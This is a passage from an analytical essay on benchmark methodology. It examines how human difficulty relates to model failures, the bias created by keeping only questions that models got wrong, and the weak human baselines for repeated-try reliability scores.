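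*The Shared Word* (2026) grouped Dutch word puzzles by how many of three human answers were right. One model, Aya Expanse 32B, solved 18% of the puzzles that all three answers got wrong and 47% of those that all three got right. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles with no correct human answer. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), 70.4% of the questions that people found hardest in one subject area were each solved by more than 90% of the 21 models. In another area, the share was 32.2%. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models also missed words that people find easy. In word puzzles with letter constraints, they missed words such as "data" and "papa" more than 92% of the time.

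A test-maker therefore cannot use how hard people find a question to predict whether a model will fail it. Whether the average relationship is positive or negative seems to depend on the questions, so −0.64 describes this exam and not people and models in general.

Kelly and colleagues also found that models did no better on seeds that all four people solved (89%) than on seeds that three of the four solved (93%). This is weak evidence that how hard a seed is for people doesn't matter for models, because the two groups differ by only one person's mistake and the researchers had removed all harder seeds. *The Shared Word* could compare puzzles where every human answer was correct with puzzles where none was.

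### Questions selected because models failed

Keeping only questions that at least one model has failed lowers scores. Suppose five models each try a question four times, with independent errors. If each try has a 99% chance of success, the question will be kept 18% of the time. If each has a 95% chance, it will be kept 64% of the time. The exam therefore contains a disproportionate share of the questions on which models are least reliable, and its scores do not show how often models fail easy questions in everyday use.

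Bowman (2021) describes an extreme version of this problem in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*. If a model ever makes mistakes, a tester can build an exam entirely from those mistakes, and the model will score zero however capable it is. A tester can do something similar to people when they disagree about the right answers, by picking questions on which a careful person is always in the minority.

Kelly and colleagues avoided the worst of this problem. The seven models whose failures decided which questions to keep were not among the 18 in the main results, and the human check and later audit removed many disputed questions. But answers from models under evaluation informed the audit and the choice of which variant to cut, and later models from the same companies as the seven may share their weaknesses. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang,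 Chen and colleagues, 2021) found that selecting questions by a model's failures hurts that model most and can make rankings unstable. Three of the seven models came from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. This imbalance may have helped OpenAI's models, which took three of the top four places, although they may also simply be more reliable.

### No human score for sixteen tries

The human baseline has a selection problem too. People answered 80.3% of the 315 original seeds correctly and 90.8% of the 136 that remained, but the second figure is calculated from the same answers used to choose those 136. Even if every seed had been equally hard, with an 80.3% chance of a correct answer, keeping only those that at least three of four people solved would have raised the observed accuracy to about 88%. A new group of people would probably score below 90.8% on the remaining seeds.

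Other tests of supposedly easy questions have had shaky human baselines. SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 everyday reasoning and trick questions, bases its human score of 83.7% on nine people. The claim on its website that they beat every model is now crossed out. Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better Than Humans*, retested people on short comprehension questions for which an earlier study had reported 90% accuracy. People scored 85% when they could reread the statements and 73% when they could not.

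Kelly and colleagues tested people only on the seeds, once each, and list this among the exam's limits. Nobody took the variants or repeated a question, so there is no human figure for family pass^4, and it can't be calculated from the 90.8% that people scored on the seeds. If people's errors were independent, they would get all 16 tries right only 21% of the time (0.908¹⁶). If anyone who solved a seed also solved everything else in its family every time, the figure would be 91%. Sixteen of the 18 models score between these two figures.

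*Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees* (Moskvina, Montero and colleagues, 2026) reports a comprehension test that provides the closest human evidence on repeated questions. The researchers recruited 40 native speakers in each of 12 languages and counted a person or model as stable on a question if all three answers were right or all three were wrong. Grok-3 was more stable than people in nine languages and DeepSeek-V3 in seven, while GPT-4o was usually less stable. The researchers suggest that people's answers vary because their attention lapses and they get tired.

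A model that is wrong every time still counts as stable in this sense. In Japanese, DeepSeek-V3 was more stable than people, although its estimated accuracy was 51% and theirs was 98%. The result also shows that people are not perfectly consistent on easy questions, so 100% is a doubtful standard for humanlike reliability.

Rakshit and colleagues consider it uninformative to compare models' consistency with people's. People's consistency depends on motivation, fatigue and practice, whereas a model's depends largely on its temperature. A model that sees its earlier answer may also take the repeated question as a hint that the answer was wrong. Kelly and colleagues avoided this problem by using separate runs, and they kept each provider's default settings, so their scores are relevant to people who use the models with those settings. But people may still take a repeated question as a hint,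 because they can't be made to forget their first answer.

Researchers could get around this by giving each person all four questions in a family of variants once, then comparing the share of people who get all four right with a model's chance of doing the same in one try at each. Kelly and colleagues already define the model's score, which they call family pass^1.
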